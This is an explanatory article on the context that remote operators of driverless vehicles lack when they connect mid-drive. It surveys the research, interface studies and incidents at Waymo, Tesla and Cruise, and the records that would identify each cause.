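# What a remote operator needs to know about an automated vehicle's recent history

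## What does a remote operator do, and what is context loss?

Companies that run vehicles without a human driver employ remote operators, who help from a distance when a vehicle's software cannot determine what to do. Suppose that one such car has stopped at roadworks on a two-lane road. Cones close one lane, and the lane in front of the car is open and empty. An operator connects, sees this scene, and is asked on the screen whether the car may go on. Thirty metres back is a temporary sign with the instruction to wait for the pilot car, a works vehicle that leads traffic through the open lane from each end in turn. The car has already passed the sign, so its forward cameras cannot show it, and a rear camera shows only the blank back. Everything on the screen suggests that the car may go on, but doing so could send it head-on into the queue coming the other way.

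### Why an automated vehicle asks for help

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive an automated vehicle. Perception software turns camera and other sensor readings into a map of objects and free space, planning software picks a path and a speed, and a controller works the steering, throttle and brakes. Developers build most of these systems for a limited set of roads and conditions, called the operational design domain. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) describes remote operation as a fallback for when a vehicle reaches the edge of that domain. A person helps the vehicle past the difficulty, and the automated journey resumes.

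A person on the spot could easily resolve many of these difficulties. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, give the example of a contractor directing traffic by hand at a construction site. Aurora (2026), a developer of driverless trucks, mentions an unusual road closure in a letter answering US Senator Edward J. Markey's questions about remote operators. The safety researcher Phil Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, lists more worrying cases, in which operators may have to judge whose turn it is at a one-lane bridge, whether a shape on the road is a person, or whether a car can safely move after a crash that might have involved a pedestrian. A live picture helps a lot in identifying the shape on the road. It helps much less after the crash, because whether the car can safely move depends on what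 happened before the operator connected.

The mix of requests also changes as the software improves. Motional, a robotaxi developer, wrote in its letter to Markey that unusual static obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and make up about 6% now. Such an obstacle is usually in plain view when the operator connects. Motional does not break down the remaining requests, so it is unclear how many depend on something that happened earlier in the drive.

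A vehicle sometimes requests help when it isn't stuck. According to the letter from Waymo, a robotaxi company, its ADS also sends requests in ambiguous situations where it could confidently proceed alone, and it resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers.

### Monitoring, assistance and driving

In remote monitoring, the operator watches the vehicle but has very little power to intervene, perhaps only a command to brake or to stop safely. In remote assistance, the operator gives the ADS information or advice while the ADS keeps driving. In remote driving, the operator steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance. The distinction between assistance and driving comes from SAE International, the engineering body whose levels of automation the industry uses. Parr, Harvey and colleagues, human-factors researchers who compared the competing schemes in 2024, quote SAE's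 definitions, in which assistance is "event-driven" and lets a trip continue, while driving is the real-time performance of some or all of the driving task. Parr and colleagues use different terms, reserving "remote assistance" for help to passengers and emergency crews and calling instructions to the vehicle "remote management".

Majstorović and colleagues sort the technical forms of assistance by the part of the ADS they support. With waypoint guidance, the operator clicks a series of points on a camera image or a map, and the vehicle plans its own motion along them. With interactive path planning, the software computes several possible paths and the operator picks one. Perception modification acts earlier in the process. The operator draws a polygon around something that the sensors have wrongly or doubtfully marked as an obstacle, and the ADS reclassifies the area as free space. All of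 these take a few clicks and require the operator to know why the vehicle has not driven on by itself.

Companies stress that an assistant only advises. Koopman objects that this distinction is a poor guide to safety, because a wrong answer about a traffic light can hurt someone even if the person who gave it had no steering wheel. The companies reply that the ADS checks every suggestion and rejects unsafe ones. Waymo cites a case in which its car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

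That check is well suited to hazards the sensors can detect at that moment. It is less promising when the operator's answer concerns a rule or the meaning of a scene, because that is what the ADS needed help with. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, cites one such failure, in which a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after an operator gave incorrect information. An adviser therefore needs the relevant facts about the drive almost as much as a remote driver does.

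### A session from trigger to release

A session runs from the moment an operator connects to a vehicle until the operator disconnects. The process starts earlier, when the ADS meets something it cannot resolve or a rider calls for help. The vehicle may then enter a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. Parr and colleagues note that this gives the operator time to learn about the incident before acting. Waymo's ADS, however, continues to drive and make decisions while its request for help is open.

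The vehicle then sends a prompt, a question or message asking for help. Motional's vehicles send a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The prompt is the first chance to give the operator some of the drive's history, but a message that only requests permission to proceed includes none.

Software then assigns an operator to the vehicle. Tesla's operators watch a queue of requests but cannot connect to a vehicle at will. Waymo matches each request with a free agent certified for that kind of task. Once connected, the operator assesses the scene from the camera views and any other information on the screen. Waymo says advice arrives, on average, "a matter of seconds" after the request, which includes transmission in both directions and the agent's reading, thinking and typing.

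Remote operators now usually give advice and much less often take control. At Motional, an agent approves the vehicle's plan or proposes another, such as two successive lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, agents also suggest or approve driving choices, and the ADS may reject, adjust or delay them. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, but its operators can take over only when the vehicle is stopped or nearly stopped, and can drive at no more than 10 miles per hour.

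After release ends the session, the ADS continues the trip, and a Waymo agent returns to a general pool to wait for a request from another vehicle. If the same car requests help again soon afterward, it may well reach a different agent. When remote help fails at Motional, the vehicle stays where it is and the company can send field staff.

### Situation awareness

Missing history affects assessment more than any other step. In this step, the operator must achieve what human-factors researchers call situation awareness, which means perceiving what is in a scene, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. Mica Endsley developed this three-level division from work with military pilots, and Mutzenich and colleagues apply it to remote operators.

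Perception, the lowest level, covers the elements of the scene, which at the roadworks are the cones, the open lane and the sign. Comprehension combines them, so a driver who has read the sign understands that traffic from both directions shares the lane and that it will not stay empty. At the third level, which Endsley calls projection, the driver expects a pilot car to appear soon, leading a line of vehicles. Mutzenich and colleagues prefer the word "prediction" for drivers, who rely on general experience, whereas an aircraft pilot might calculate from instruments.

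The levels are useful for analysing a judgement, but people may not go through them in order. Mutzenich and colleagues showed ten licensed British drivers eight videos of real roads, stopped each video, and asked them to say aloud what was happening and what would happen next. The answers mixed comprehension with prediction, and the researchers concluded that awareness of a remote scene builds up flexibly, with each informing the other. The sample was small, the volunteers watched on home computers, and none of them had to make decisions for a vehicle. The result is plausible as a description of how people talk about a road scene on video, and it suggests how one missing fact could affect both comprehension and prediction. An operator who never saw the sign can perceive every cone correctly, still misunderstand the lane, and so predict that the way ahead will be clear.

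### What context loss is

Context loss is the operator's lack of facts about the drive before the session that bear on the decision to be made. Not knowing about the sign at the roadworks is an example. Not knowing about a cyclist currently hidden behind a van does not count, because the cyclist is part of the present scene. The colour of a shopfront that the car passed ten minutes ago does not count either, because the decision does not depend on it.

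How the operator can get the missing fact depends on whether the ADS read the sign correctly. If it did, and stopped because of the sign, the system has the explanation but did not send it to the operator. If the ADS misread the sign or never detected it, the system's data on why it stopped will not contain the fact, and the operator would need the recorded images.

Remote operators have other handicaps that research on remote driving has studied closely, including latency, the delay between an event at the vehicle and its appearance on the operator's screen, or between a command and its execution. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives median one-way latencies of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. Staff in Senator Edward J. Markey's office collected other figures, including 200 milliseconds at Nuro and, at Motional, 300 from vehicle to operator but only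 80 in the other direction. They cite research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and found no research or federal standard that sets a comparable limit for remote assistance. These delays are serious for someone steering a moving car, but they hardly matter for the operator at the roadworks, because the car is standing still and passed the sign long before the video link opened.

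A remote operator's view is also poorer than a driver's. Mutzenich and colleagues note that the picture is limited in size and flat, so the operator must judge depth without the cues available at the scene. Sound can be missing too. In a preliminary test, the researchers found that road noise probably helped viewers gauge speed, but they removed it from the main experiment because some participants might not have had their audio on. An operator in an office chair also cannot feel the car's motion, such as hard braking or a wheel striking a kerb.

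Context loss would remain even if all of these handicaps were removed. An operator with no link delay, a full panoramic view in depth, perfect sound and a seat that moves with the car would perceive as much as a person who had just stepped into the car, but still would not know about the sign. A head-mounted display, one of the remedies that Majstorović and colleagues survey, can improve the view of the present scene but cannot by itself bring back an earlier one. The handicaps and context loss do overlap in one case, because a jolt ten seconds before the session is both a missing sensation and a missing piece of history, and live sound or motion would arrive too late to convey it.

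### Joining a drive and watching one

Someone who has followed a drive from the start, in the vehicle or on a screen, already understands the situation and only has to add each new fact. An operator who has to "drop in", as Mutzenich and colleagues put it, must work out the whole situation before responding to a request. Koopman doubts that operators will always have time for this when a request arrives at short notice.

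Koopman notes that people who supervise an automated vehicle through long quiet periods grow complacent and react slowly when it misbehaves, so an operator who had been watching continuously might well have missed the sign too. But that operator at least had the chance to see it, and may remember that the car passed something at the side of the road. An operator who joins late can't tell from the screen that they missed a sign, because the empty lane ahead looks the same whether or not the car has passed one.

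Waymo says that its remote agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle or group of vehicles, and it rejects the comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight for its whole duration. It has too few agents to monitor every vehicle continuously. In February 2026, Waymo reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 vehicles. The fleet was providing more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, which is less than two minutes per ride.

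The fleet has since grown. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, put it at 4,000 vehicles in October, with 20,000 planned by the end of 2027. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, adds a reported aim of 8,000 by the end of 2026. If the number of agents on duty had stayed at 70, each would now serve about 57 vehicles. That would not necessarily mean more work for each agent, since Waymo told Markey that requests per mile had fallen materially and that staffing would change as they fell further. None of the seven companies, including Waymo, would tell the senator's office how often their vehicles request help.

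## Which parts of the vehicle's history does the operator need?

On a twenty-minute ride, a car passes dozens of signs and hundreds of other road users, and hardly any of them matter to the question the operator has to answer. The operator has usually seen none of them. Under German law, as *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) explains, an operator becomes involved only when the vehicle meets an event it cannot handle and submits a request.

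*Investigating intervention road scenarios for teleoperation of autonomous vehicles*, by Felix Tener and Joel Lanir of the University of Haifa, classifies situations in which vehicles need help, based on interviews with 14 specialists. Such a classification covers the scene that operators find when they connect. The history behind that scene falls into five kinds: rules from signs the car has passed, events shortly before the stop, the ADS's attempts to continue, advice from an earlier operator, and the trip's route and passengers.

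### Rules from signs already passed

Many signs set a rule that still applies long after the sign has left the cameras' view. Suppose a temporary sign lowers the limit on a main road from 50 to 30 miles per hour, and half a mile later the car stops for a fallen branch. A remote driver who takes over there sees a wide, straight road and may well drive at 50. The live view offers only indirect clues, such as the speed of other traffic or a repeat of the sign further on. The ADS map can supply a permanent limit, but it may not include one that a road crew introduced that morning.

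Closed lanes are more deceptive because they tend to be empty. If the car has passed a sign for the end of the left lane and then stops behind a broken-down van in the right lane, the left lane looks like the obvious way around it. An operator who approves that route sends the car towards a barrier or a work crew that may still be out of sight. Missing a detour is a mistake that takes longer to discover, because an operator who never saw the "road closed ahead" sign can guide the car past an obstacle and into a street with no exit. Signs banning a turn often stand just before the junction, so a car waiting at the junction has already passed them, and the side street looks like any other on the operator's screen.

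Rules also end, as the 30 limit does at the next sign with a different number. An operator who knows only about the first sign would then make the opposite mistake and drive too slowly. The operator therefore needs to know the rule in force now, which depends on every relevant sign since the first one. Any display of past signs would have to keep track of which rules still apply.

Familiarity with the area can replace some of this information. In *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?*, Hardin, Salvini and colleagues surveyed 16 professional remote drivers at five companies and interviewed four such drivers at more length. The drivers felt that knowing the local streets was essential, because it let them concentrate on driving and prepare for difficult junctions, crowded areas and patches of weak network coverage. Someone who knows a junction well may also know its turn ban without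 having seen the sign. But local knowledge doesn't help with temporary signs, and an assistant who serves cars in several cities from one office cannot know every street.

### Events before the stop

At an all-way stop in the United States, the driver who arrives first goes first. An operator who connects to a car waiting at one sees several stopped vehicles but not the order in which they arrived, which fifteen seconds of earlier video would show. If the operator lets the car go too soon, it may pull out at the same time as the driver whose turn it is.

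Signals between people disappear even faster. In *You, Me, and the AV*, Tener, Lanir and Boker describe a driver who waits for another driver's signal before entering a busy junction, and note that the signal is often a small gesture or a glance. They also mention a police officer directing traffic where the lights have failed. Suppose this officer has just raised a palm to the car and turned away to deal with another lane. An operator who connects now sees the officer's back and a gap in the traffic, and may send the car through because nothing in view shows that the officer told it to wait.

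The operator also needs to know how long the car has been waiting. A lorry that has stood in front of it for five seconds is probably in a queue, but after five minutes it is more likely to be unloading. The two can look identical on live video, unless the lorry's hazard lights are on or someone is carrying boxes. An operator who mistakes a queuing lorry for a parked one may let the car overtake it in the oncoming lane, while the opposite mistake leaves the passengers behind a lorry that will not move for half an hour. Similarly, a traffic light that has been red for one minute is normal, but one that has been red for ten is probably faulty. In both cases, showing the elapsed time on the screen would give the operator this information.

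Sometimes a past event is the only evidence of a present danger. A child behind a parked van is hidden from the operator's live video, but earlier video might show that the child ran there six seconds before the session and did not come out. Without the earlier video, the street looks clear and the operator has no reason to tell the car to wait.

### What the ADS tried, and why it gave up

Suppose a car is stopped behind a delivery lorry, with a gap alongside that looks wide enough to drive through. In the past minute the car has twice moved out and braked. The live view shows none of this, except perhaps that the car now stands at a slight angle. An operator with only that view would naturally advise going round the lorry, which the ADS has already been trying to do.

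Whether that advice is wrong depends on why the attempts failed. If an oncoming bus forced the car back and the bus has now gone, a third attempt makes sense. If the sensors detected a cable hanging across the gap, too thin to stand out on compressed video, the ADS will probably reject the advice again. The operator can then keep repeating the advice and the ADS can keep rejecting it, with neither having the information behind the other's plan.

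The error becomes more dangerous when the operator can overrule the sensors, as in perception modification. A shape that one sensor detected for half a second may be spray or steam, but one that the cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) all detected for twenty seconds is much more likely to be solid. An operator who sees nothing on the video needs to know which sensors detected the shape, and for how long, before declaring the space free.

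Telling the operator why the vehicle stopped is useful, but it can also mislead them. If the automated driving system has classified a person crouching beside a car as debris, a message about debris may make the operator less likely to look closely.

### Advice from an earlier operator

Suppose a firefighter tells an operator over the car's intercom that a closed street will reopen shortly, and the operator tells the car to wait. When the car requests help again, a second operator who hasn't heard this sees a fire engine and a closed street, and orders a long detour. That mistake only wastes time. A more serious one could follow if the first operator marked a sheet of plastic on the road as free space, and the correction is still in force after something solid has blown on top of the plastic. The second operator may take the empty patch on the map for a sensor reading when it is a colleague's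 judgement about a scene that has since changed. Live video would show the object but not who told the software to ignore it.

In remote driving, one person can also replace another during a trip. The drivers whom Hardin and colleagues interviewed saw this as an advantage of the job, since a colleague can take over the vehicle during a break and nobody has to find a parking space. One of them, however, could not imagine wanting to change drivers mid-trip, because it takes time to get oriented in new surroundings. A replacement driver does not know what the first driver saw, heard and decided, including plans that have had no visible effect yet, such as staying out of a lane with deep water further on.

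### The route and the passengers

The outside cameras show where the car is, but not where it is going. Two ways round a blocked street can look equally good even if only one leads to the entrance where a passenger with a walking frame needs to get out. An operator who draws a path or drives the car therefore needs to know the destination. An operator who only approves a plan can often do without it, because the ADS has the destination and can compare the routes.

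Passengers' requests are easier to overlook. Suppose a passenger feels ill, presses the button to stop, and the car pulls over. An operator who connects a minute later may see a stationary car on an open road, assume the software is stuck, and send the car on with the passenger still inside. A cabin camera would show someone sitting quietly, just as a contented passenger might. If the company has separate staff for talking to riders, one of them may know why the car stopped.

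### How the task changes the need

A remote driver and an assistant who answers a single question can need different parts of the same car's history. For example, a car might stop behind a double-parked van on a street with a temporary speed limit. The assistant only has to say whether the car may pass the van, while the remote driver has to drive the car past it and through the next few streets.

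| Missing fact | Answering "May I pass this van?" | Driving past the van and on |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary speed limit | Not needed, because the ADS controls the speed | Needed until a new limit applies |
| Turn ban at the next junction | Not needed if the pass ends before the junction | Needed before choosing a direction |
| How long the van has stood there | Needed to tell a parked van from a queue | Needed for the same reason |
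| Earlier attempts to pass | Needed, since the ADS may repeat a plan that failed | Needed mainly for what the sensors detected |
| An earlier operator's advice | Needed if it concerned this van | Needed for the streets ahead as well |
| Destination and passengers' requests | Needed only if a passenger wants to get out | Needed throughout |

A remote assistant may need only one fact, but needs it immediately because the session can be over in seconds. A remote driver needs more facts at the start, but regains some of the missing context by seeing new signs during the drive. In the survey by Hardin and colleagues, most drivers never drove for more than two hours at a stretch, preferred sessions of about one hour, and usually drove at less than 35 miles per hour. The speed limit is a constant concern for these drivers but hardly ever matters to a Tesla operator, who can only drive very slowly.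 A turn ban, however, applies at any speed.

The history an operator needs also depends on how the question is worded. The operator can answer "Is the light green?" from the current picture alone, but answering "May I go?" from the same picture also requires every earlier fact that determines who has priority. A yes-or-no question can also leave out a better option. An operator who learns that the van ahead is at the back of a funeral procession would look for another street rather than choose between passing now and passing later.

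### What operators and experts ask for

The most direct request for this information comes from *Driving from a Distance* (2022), for which Tener and Lanir observed several remote operation sessions and interviewed 14 experts. They turned the difficulties they found into suggestions for designers. DriveU.auto's *Teleoperation Interfaces* (2022) summarises eight of these suggestions, two of which concern history. One is to emphasise the reason for the intervention, with a short message on the screen or a layer drawn over the video, so that the operator can grasp the problem quickly. The other is to add road information, such as the speed limit and detours that are off limits, for operators who take over in the middle of a drive. A driver who had been in the car would know these things, but they "are not immediately obvious" to a newcomer.

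DriveU.auto, which supported the research, sells video links for remote operation, so it has a commercial interest in the subject but no obvious one in these two suggestions. The study sorts operators' difficulties into six categories: the lack of physical sensation, cognition and perception, video and communication quality, interaction with people, impaired visibility, and the lack of sound. Missing history is not among them, and most of them would trouble even an operator who had followed the drive from its beginning.

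In *Far Out*, Graf (2024) reports a more systematic attempt, made with Heinrich Hussmann, to list what an operator needs. In the first of two studies, 18 IT professionals from the car industry sat in front of a switched-off screen and described what they expected to see. The screen then showed the road from a vehicle that needed help. The participants said which functions they would like, drove the vehicle to a safe place with a steering wheel and pedals, and then discussed the experience. Their answers yielded 80 distinct needs. In the second study, ten people from the same industry chose needs from this list, scored each from one to five, and assigned each to a main or a secondary display. This reduced the list to 20.

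Few of the 80 needs concern the past. Three cover the vehicle's issues, locations and actions, each combining past, present and future. A fourth is the result of past detections, which the participants thought might help expert operators. A fifth is the date of the last vehicle inspection, from which an operator can learn little about the current drive. Nobody asked for an earlier operator's advice or how long the car had been waiting. In the shorter list of 20, only "vehicle issues" still refers to the past explicitly, though "traffic rules", which is also on that list and includes the speed limit, could be counted as a second.

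The scores are more favourable than the count. Six of the ten participants gave the highest score to vehicle issues, four to traffic rules, and eight to objects and obstacles. Nobody gave it to task objectives, such as time limits and progress, and all ten moved these to the secondary display. With ten people, differences of one or two votes mean very little.

The list is not a reliable ranking of what operators need, for reasons more important than the small numbers. None of the participants had relevant experience of controlling automated vehicles remotely. The second group also worked from a scenario in which an obstacle blocked the car at a crossroads, among other cars and pedestrians. Everything that mattered was in view, so the participants had little reason to think of a sign the car had passed two streets earlier. People can only ask for information that they know they lack, so an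 operator who has never learned that a missed sign caused a bad decision will not ask to see past signs. Operators may also ask for a long list of past events and then never look at it during a real session. A request is a good reason to build and test a display, but it does not show that the display would help.

Isak Lindgren and Alexander Larsson Vahlberg designed an interface at Einride, a Swedish company with a driverless electric truck. *Remote Operation in a Modern Context* (Lindgren and Larsson Vahlberg, 2023) describes an event log that lists, in chronological order, what the truck has done, which obstacles it has detected, which parts have failed, and outside events such as an unusually slippery road. The log was meant to address context loss, though they didn't use that term. They wanted operators to understand "how they ended up in their current situation", and expected this to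 matter most once one person looked after several trucks and often had to diagnose a new problem. A separate task view lists the steps of the job that the truck has completed and those still to come.

Nine Einride engineers and professional remote operators tried the interface on recorded drives. The log and the task view were among the most popular elements because they helped the testers understand what was happening and why. Several testers opened the task view without being prompted. This result deserves more weight than Graf's scores as a sign of what operators want, since most of the testers used Einride's existing interface at least a couple of times a week, but it still only reports preferences. The recordings covered the start-up procedure, reversing into a loading bay and ordinary city driving, and none began with a truck stuck partway through a journey. The testers also didn't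 use a version without the log for comparison.

The test showed that the clock times in the log made it hard to judge whether an entry was still relevant. An operator who reads "14:32:10" has to look at the clock and subtract, which "40 seconds ago" would avoid. The designers also offered a smaller dashboard without the speed limit, which they thought might be secondary. However, the speed limit is one of the two examples in the advice for people who join mid-drive. Some testers wanted to write log entries themselves. An operator could use these to tell the next one about a conversation with a firefighter or a blocked street, which the truck's software might not record.

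## What has happened on the road when remote operators stepped in?

Public records describe only a few cases in which a remote operator's advice or driving came just before a crash or a traffic violation. None of the published accounts shows that context loss was the cause, and in several cases another explanation fits better.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students. Its red lights flashed and its two stop arms, signs that swing out on the driver's side, were extended. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what happened next in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car coming the other way was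 the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The stopped Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by in the lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. A car behind it did the same, and there was no crash.

Senator Markey's office cited this failure in its report. The NTSB relied on video for the vehicles' movements, and the bus carried several outside cameras. The NTSB's account does not cover what was on the agent's screen, when the session began or how long the agent looked before answering.

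News reports have filled some of the gaps with inferences. Shepardson (2026) wrote in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the question, but the NTSB gives no reason for it. A headline in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), states a conclusion that the NTSB has not reached. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) puts the car behind the bus, but it was facing the front of the bus.

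The agent was wrong about the present scene, not about what had happened earlier. The bus's lights and arms were active when the agent answered, so a clear live picture would have been enough. Earlier video could still have helped, because an agent who had watched the bus pull up and the arms swing out would have had more than one chance to notice them, but the mistake itself needs another explanation.

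Latency is the easiest explanation to rule out, because the arms stayed out from the question until the car drove off, and a picture delayed by a fraction of a second would still have shown them. Poor video is more plausible. The car was facing east under a clear sky about half an hour after sunrise, so low sun may have dazzled its forward cameras. A passing car may have briefly blocked the view of the arms. The agent may also have been inattentive or pressed the wrong button.

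The wording of the question could also have contributed, although nothing in it leads the agent toward a "No". It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and a hurried agent could take "signals" to mean the turn indicators. It also doesn't indicate that the car will drive on if the answer is "No".

The NTSB released its account on 3 March 2026, calling it preliminary, and was still investigating in November. The Austin school district and Waymo are parties to the investigation, which includes an incident two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026) reports a further incident on 25 March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would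 mean 2027 at the earliest.

### School bus violations and the recall query

Waymo cars have also passed stopped school buses for reasons unrelated to remote agents. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles and filed a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to a software release of 20 August. The ADS has features that stop it from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the ADS predicted the actions of other road users, so a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved on. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this and had installed a fix in every affected vehicle by 17 November 2025.

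The case on East Oltorf Street came eight weeks after the fix. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete. The Austin school district alone had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

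Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that NHTSA has kept the total confidential, and that Waymo reports no citations since March. The recall query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. NHTSA will look for the causes of the later incidents, which could include wrong answers from agents. Nobody has published how many of the cars sent an agent a question before passing a bus, so we cannot treat the January case as typical.

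An earlier Waymo error also involved something in view. Koopman recounts that in January 2024, a Waymo car ran a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, presumably in reaction to the car, though no injuries were reported. Latency is a more plausible cause here than in Austin, because a traffic light can change between the operator's glance and the car's movement, but the operator misreading the light would explain the error just as well.

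### Tesla's crashes under remote driving

Tesla has reported three crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving. The first two were in Austin, and in both, an employee riding in the car as a safety monitor had asked for help. In July 2025, the ADS did not move the car forward. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* reports that the operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph.

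In January 2026, a monitor asked for help with navigation. The federal crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043* (2026), records that the operator took over while the car was stopped and drove straight ahead. The car hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, which scraped the front-left wing and tyre.

The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026, after a car had stopped on a dead-end residential road. As the operator tried to get it out, the car went onto a grassy slope and struck what Tesla's report calls a "hidden tree stump" at 2 mph. Nobody was hurt. According to Electrek, this is the only Tesla report that lists a remote driver in the operator-type field. A search of the federal data by that field would therefore miss both Austin crashes.

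The reports give the sequence of events and the speeds, but not the reasons the operators hit anything. Poor handling may well have caused both Austin crashes, since the fence and the barricade were stationary and at least one camera should have shown each of them before the impact. The damage to one front corner in January suggests that the operator misjudged the clearance on that side, which is easy to do on a flat screen. The report gives the time as 03:44, so the street was probably dark.

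Latency could have made this worse. Markey's staff cited a delay of 300 milliseconds as potentially dangerous for remote driving, and a car at 9 mph covers about 1.2 metres in that time. At 2 mph it covers less than 30 centimetres, so latency is a poor explanation for the stump. An object hidden in grass would be hard to see on any video, and even a person standing next to the car might have missed it.

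In both Austin crashes, the remote operator may have lacked context from before they stepped in. The car in January may have passed signs warning of the roadworks before it stopped. In July, the ADS may have refused to go forward because it had detected the kerb or the fence, in which case the operator overrode a sound decision without knowing the reason for it. The reports mention no signs and give no reason for the refusal, so both possibilities are guesses.

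The presence of safety monitors is weak evidence against context loss, because each monitor had been in the car before the operator connected and could in principle have told the operator what they had missed. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the monitors were behind the wheel, while the federal report on the January crash records only that a monitor was present. Nobody has published what either monitor told the operator, or whether monitor and operator could talk while the car was moving.

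Electrek points out that all three remote interventions in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but crash reports include only crashes. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take over, so these cases cannot be used to calculate a crash rate for remote driving.

### The Cruise crash and its video clips

In the most serious case, the car acted without a remote operator's advice. At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response to the crash, and announced the publication of the firm's report in a filing with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

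*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines that report's timeline with one from an accompanying technical analysis. The robotaxi ran over the pedestrian and stopped 1.78 seconds after first touching her. It started to pull over 0.05 seconds later because the ADS had misclassified the crash as a side impact. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, and came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact.

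Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds, when the car was already pulling over. No operator had approved the manoeuvre, so an operator's lack of context did not cause the dragging. Koopman argues that the ADS should have waited for permission, because it had tracked a pedestrian until just before the impact and then lost her. An operator deciding whether to give that permission would have needed the same few seconds of history, because the pedestrian was under the car by then. A wide-angle side camera showed her feet and lower legs, but an operator could easily have overlooked them in one of several small pictures.

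After a Waymo crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the response followed a safer order. The car hit a nine-year-old girl and stopped in its lane. She fell, then walked to the kerb. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road. The NTSB does not explain in its account how the agent knew the way was clear.

The clips the Cruise car sent covered only part of the event. A three-second clip reached the remote centre within seconds. Koopman says it shows just the collision, but Dan Luu, who published detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, says it covers the three seconds immediately after the collision, with sound. If Luu is right, it included about the first second of the dragging. A silent 14-second clip followed at 9:32 p.m. It shows the Nissan hitting the pedestrian and throwing her in front of the robotaxi, but not the pull-over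 or the dragging. The full 45-second video became available at 2:14 a.m., and Cruise's crisis team received it at 6:28.

Meanwhile, Cruise's staff in San Francisco made a video for journalists from the 14-second clip and drafted a statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the pedestrian. According to Luu, the first known message within Cruise about the dragging came at 3:45 a.m. An engineer had noticed in the data from the first remote session that the car stopped beside the neighbouring vehicle and then went one or two car lengths further.

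This is the clearest recorded example of people misunderstanding an event because a clip ended too early, but those people were not remote operators deciding what a car should do. They also had other evidence, including a contractor's photographs of a trail of blood at the scene. The clip also doesn't explain everything Cruise left out later. On 3 October a Cruise employee telephoned the California Public Utilities Commission and, according to the commission, said the car had stopped immediately and did not mention the dragging. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by then.

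It is less clear what the remote operators understood. In Cruise's internal review, one recalled seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bump, and another that the car "was already pulling over to the side". These recollections do not quite support Koopman's inference that the remote team seemed to know of the dragging almost at once, because someone can watch a car pull over without realising that a person is trapped under it. Cruise had laid off both operators before Quinn Emanuel tried to interview them. The Fortune article *In a single night ...* (Mathews, 2024) reports that the investigators had to rely on an employee's notes and never established exactly what the remote team saw.

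At 9:37 p.m., after the crash, emergency crews used the car's communication link to ask the remote staff not to move it. A later operator would need to know about this request.

### Records that would identify the cause

Each explanation would leave different traces in the records of a session.

| Explanation | Record to examine | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Context loss | Connection time, earlier video, and a capture of the operator's screen | The deciding fact appeared only before the connection, and nothing on the screen conveyed it |
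| Inattention or a slip | Screen capture with the time of each click | The fact was clear on the screen, but the operator answered too fast to have checked, or was busy with something else |
| Poor video | Screen capture beside the car's original recording | The fact is clear in the original and unrecognisable on the screen |
| Latency | Synchronised times for each picture and command | The response suited the picture on the screen but came too late for the actual scene |
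| A leading or unclear question | The exact prompt and the choice of answers | Other operators answer differently when the wording changes |
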